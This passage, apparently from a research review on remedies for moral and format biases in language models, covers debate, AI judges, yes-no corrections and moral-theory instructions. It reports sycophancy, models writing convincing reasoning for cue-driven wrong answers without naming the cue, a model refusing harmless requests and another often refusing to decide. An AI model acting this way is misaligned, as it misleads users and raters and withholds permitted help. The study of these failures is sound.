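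A moral version of this method would need examples with an agreed answer. The best candidates are cases in which the same patient bears the risks of acting and of doing nothing, since hardly any moral theory supports the more dangerous option merely because it involves no action. A developer could fine-tune a model to choose the lower risk in such cases. The model might overgeneralize, however, and start to approve of killing one person to save several others. The developer could check for this by testing the model afterwards on cases in which the risks fall on different people.

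### Feedback under written principles

A written set of principles is easier to inspect than the habits of thousands of raters. Anyone could read and object to a principle that harm by omission counts as much as harm by action, for example. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters' preferences, so they regard their findings as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models, though they did not test this alternative.

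Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the judgements of the people who write principles, and of the AI judges that increasingly replace raters, may also fail to measure anything stable. The principles a writer chooses can depend on which cases she considered first, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. Instructions can also have unintended effects. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, written instructions telling a judge to value qualities such as social harmony made small models somewhat more sycophantic.

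AI judges have biases of their own. In the position test in Chua's study, GPT-3.5 judged which of two answers was better, and it changed its verdict 51 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. A developer could ask for a verdict in both orders and keep only those that agree, but would lose about half of the comparisons with that model. Newer judges may be more stable, but a stable judge can still apply a biased reading of a principle every time.

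### Debate and help for raters

Some judgements are too difficult for one rater, for example because an answer is long or depends on specialist knowledge. Shah and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, so their plan relies on AI systems to help supervise. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. If each side exposes the other's mistakes, the judge may be able to recognise a good answer that she could not have found alone.

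Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the success of debate depends partly on how people reason. If judges prefer the more confident speaker or the side they already agree with, debate will reward confidence and agreement with the judge. They proposed studying this with people as the debaters, which does not require advanced AI.

Recchia and colleagues showed people a model's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a debate. This helped on questions the model had got wrong but not overall, so the arguments seem to have reduced people's trust in mistaken answers, with some loss on other questions. Because the questions had right answers, the experiment cannot show how a debate would affect a moral bias.

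Debate should help most when a bias comes from overlooking something. A rater who thinks only about the 20 deaths from the vaccine might change her mind when the other side mentions the 100 from the disease. But the students in Spranca's experiments saw the act and the omission side by side, and most still judged the act more harshly, so hearing both arguments would probably not change the verdict of people like them. Debate might still produce written reasons, which a developer could use to tell whether raters were defending a principle or had misunderstood the numbers.

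### Correcting answers of "yes" and "no"

Some remedies adjust a model's answers without changing the model. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova tested two ways of adjusting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in 16 models with publicly released weights. They used about 4,000 factual questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The correct answer to half of them was "yes".

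The first method measures the model's general preference for "yes" or "no". It records the log probability of each word when the model is given no question, then subtracts these values from the log probabilities for each real question. The second method measures the preference on a sample of the real questions. If the log probability of "yes" is on average 1.2 higher than that of "no", the method subtracts 0.6 from every "yes" and adds 0.6 to every "no". A question with −0.5 for "yes" and −1.0 for "no" would then have −1.1 and −0.4, so the answer would change from "yes" to "no".

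The table gives the change in average yes–no bias. A change of −100 per cent means that the method reduced the bias to zero, and a larger fall means that it created a bias in the opposite direction. The prompts with examples began with two questions and their answers.

| Method | Questions | Change in bias, no examples | Change in bias, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correction | Facts about things | −151% | −56% |
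| General correction | Short described situations | −136% | −208% |
| Correction from a sample | Facts about things | −102% | −93% |
| Correction from a sample | Short described situations | −91% | −106% |

The sample-based correction nearly eliminated the bias each time and raised accuracy by between 1 and 7 per cent. The general correction usually overshot, and in one condition it produced an opposite bias about as large as the original. It presumably overshot because the models had no fixed preference for either answer. Three of the four model families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on the other.

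Bhatt and Ivanova also found less yes–no bias, on average, in instruction-tuned models than in the corresponding base models. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 3.1. The two studies used different models and very different questions, so a correction that works for factual questions may fail for moral dilemmas.

The second method needs a set of questions on which an unbiased model would say "yes" half the time. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but asking each question in both its original and reversed forms could provide the balance. A consistent model that has to take a side should say "yes" to exactly one of "Is approving the vaccine right?" and "Is approving it wrong?" The correction would still affect only the words "yes" and "no", so it could not remove the tendency to affirm that Huang found in a model whose plain yes/no answers looked balanced, and it would not reduce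 omission bias. Huang's free-text method avoids both words, but it can't correct a model whose users ask for a "yes" or a "no".

### Instructions to follow a moral theory

Users and developers can also tell a finished model which moral theory to apply. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, studied this as a legal problem. Some legal systems have taken a position on whether officials may sacrifice some people to save others. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground. A judge who consults a chatbot should not unknowingly receive advice based on a different principle.

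The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, repeating each 25 to 100 times. Without instructions on how to decide, the models were generally more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save more. The researchers then told the models to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds (following duties and rights that hold regardless of how many lives are at stake), or by balancing the two.

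GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 largely ignored the deontological instruction. The newer o3-mini followed it faithfully but did not balance the two theories when told to. The version published in 2026 adds four models from other companies, according to its summary, which Roth (2026) quotes in the blog post *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured the utilitarian option and responded little to instructions.

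Engel and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot yet fully align a model's advice with the law or public opinion. The failure to balance the number of people affected against limits on what one may do to a person is the biggest problem for general use, because many people's considered views combine the two. Even when an instruction does change a model's moral outlook, the model may still give different verdicts when the wording or order of the cases changes, which the instruction does not address.

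The models' readiness to sacrifice one person also seems to conflict with the strong preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though the dilemmas and questions were different. A developer who measured only trolley cases might train a model to give more weight to rights, and so worsen its omission bias in ordinary advice.

### Asking for reasons

In Chua's experiments, asking a model to reason step by step before it answered often failed to expose its bias. The researchers read 1,040 answers in which a model had followed a misleading cue, and for most kinds of cue the reasoning never mentioned the cue. On MMLU questions, 27 per cent of all GPT-3.5's answers contained a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue had suggested. Consistency training reduced this to 15 per cent.

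Such arguments could mislead raters as well as users. A rater who cannot check every step may reward fluent justifications, and training would then produce more of them. Moral justifications are particularly hard to check, because there is usually a respectable principle to support either side of a dilemma.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In Huang's tests, reasoning reduced some format biases, did not change others and created a new one. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and justice in the particular situation. The models applied rules more rigidly than people did. Asking them to give reasons made little difference, but certain prompts made them somewhat more flexible.

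### Correcting too much

A remedy can remove a defensible judgement along with an error. Developers could tell that the yes–no corrections overshot and that Gemini refused harmless requests because those tests had right answers. On a moral question, a developer may see only that the measured bias has fallen. A model trained to treat acts and omissions alike would score well on a test for omission bias, even though professional philosophers are almost evenly divided on whether it should treat them alike. Training a model with an agreement detector that labelled contested moral opinions as false would lead it to argue with users who have good reasons for their views.

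One safeguard is to include pairs of cases that ought to be judged differently. Suppose that in one version John recommends the dressing to make Lendl ill, and in the other he stays silent because he has forgotten about the allergy. A good judge should blame him more for the recommendation. A model that blames him equally in both no longer responds to intention. Developers could run such pairs alongside the ordinary matched pairs, and reject a remedy that removes the difference in blame from both kinds.

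| Method | Bias addressed | Evidence | Known failure or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of answers | Preference for a position | Follows from how reward models learn | Slightly weakens real differences; no effect on biases about content |
| Repeated and reworded items | Framing effects, scores without an opinion behind them | Reveal inconsistency; benefit to a trained model untested | Miss biases that raters show consistently |
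| More time to deliberate | Order and framing effects | No improvement among philosophers | Can increase confidence in wrong answers |
| Weighting raters by consistency | Mainly noise | Effect on reward models unknown | Favours steady biases and may make the model stricter |
| Agreement penalty | Sycophancy | Proof, and a related trial with best-of-N | Needs a reliable detector; may punish justified agreement |
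| Consistency training | Sycophancy and other cues | Good in GPT-3.5 and Gemma, small gain in Gemini | Did not transfer to order or wording; can spread a bad answer |
| Fine-tuning towards an agreed answer | Extrapolation bias | Large reduction in one model | Could replace a defensible moral view where no answer is agreed |
| Written principles | Biases of raters | Proposed as an alternative; instructions can add sycophancy | Authors and AI judges have biases too |
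| Debate and help for raters | Mistakes that one rater would miss | Better on questions the model got wrong, but not overall | May not move people who have already seen both sides |
| Token-level correction | Yes–no bias | Good on factual questions in 16 models | Needs balanced questions; the general version overcorrects |
| Instruction to follow a moral theory | Unwanted moral leanings | Mixed results in seven models | Models ignore it, refuse to decide or fail to balance |
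| Requested reasoning | Format biases | Mixed | Can produce convincing arguments for a biased answer |
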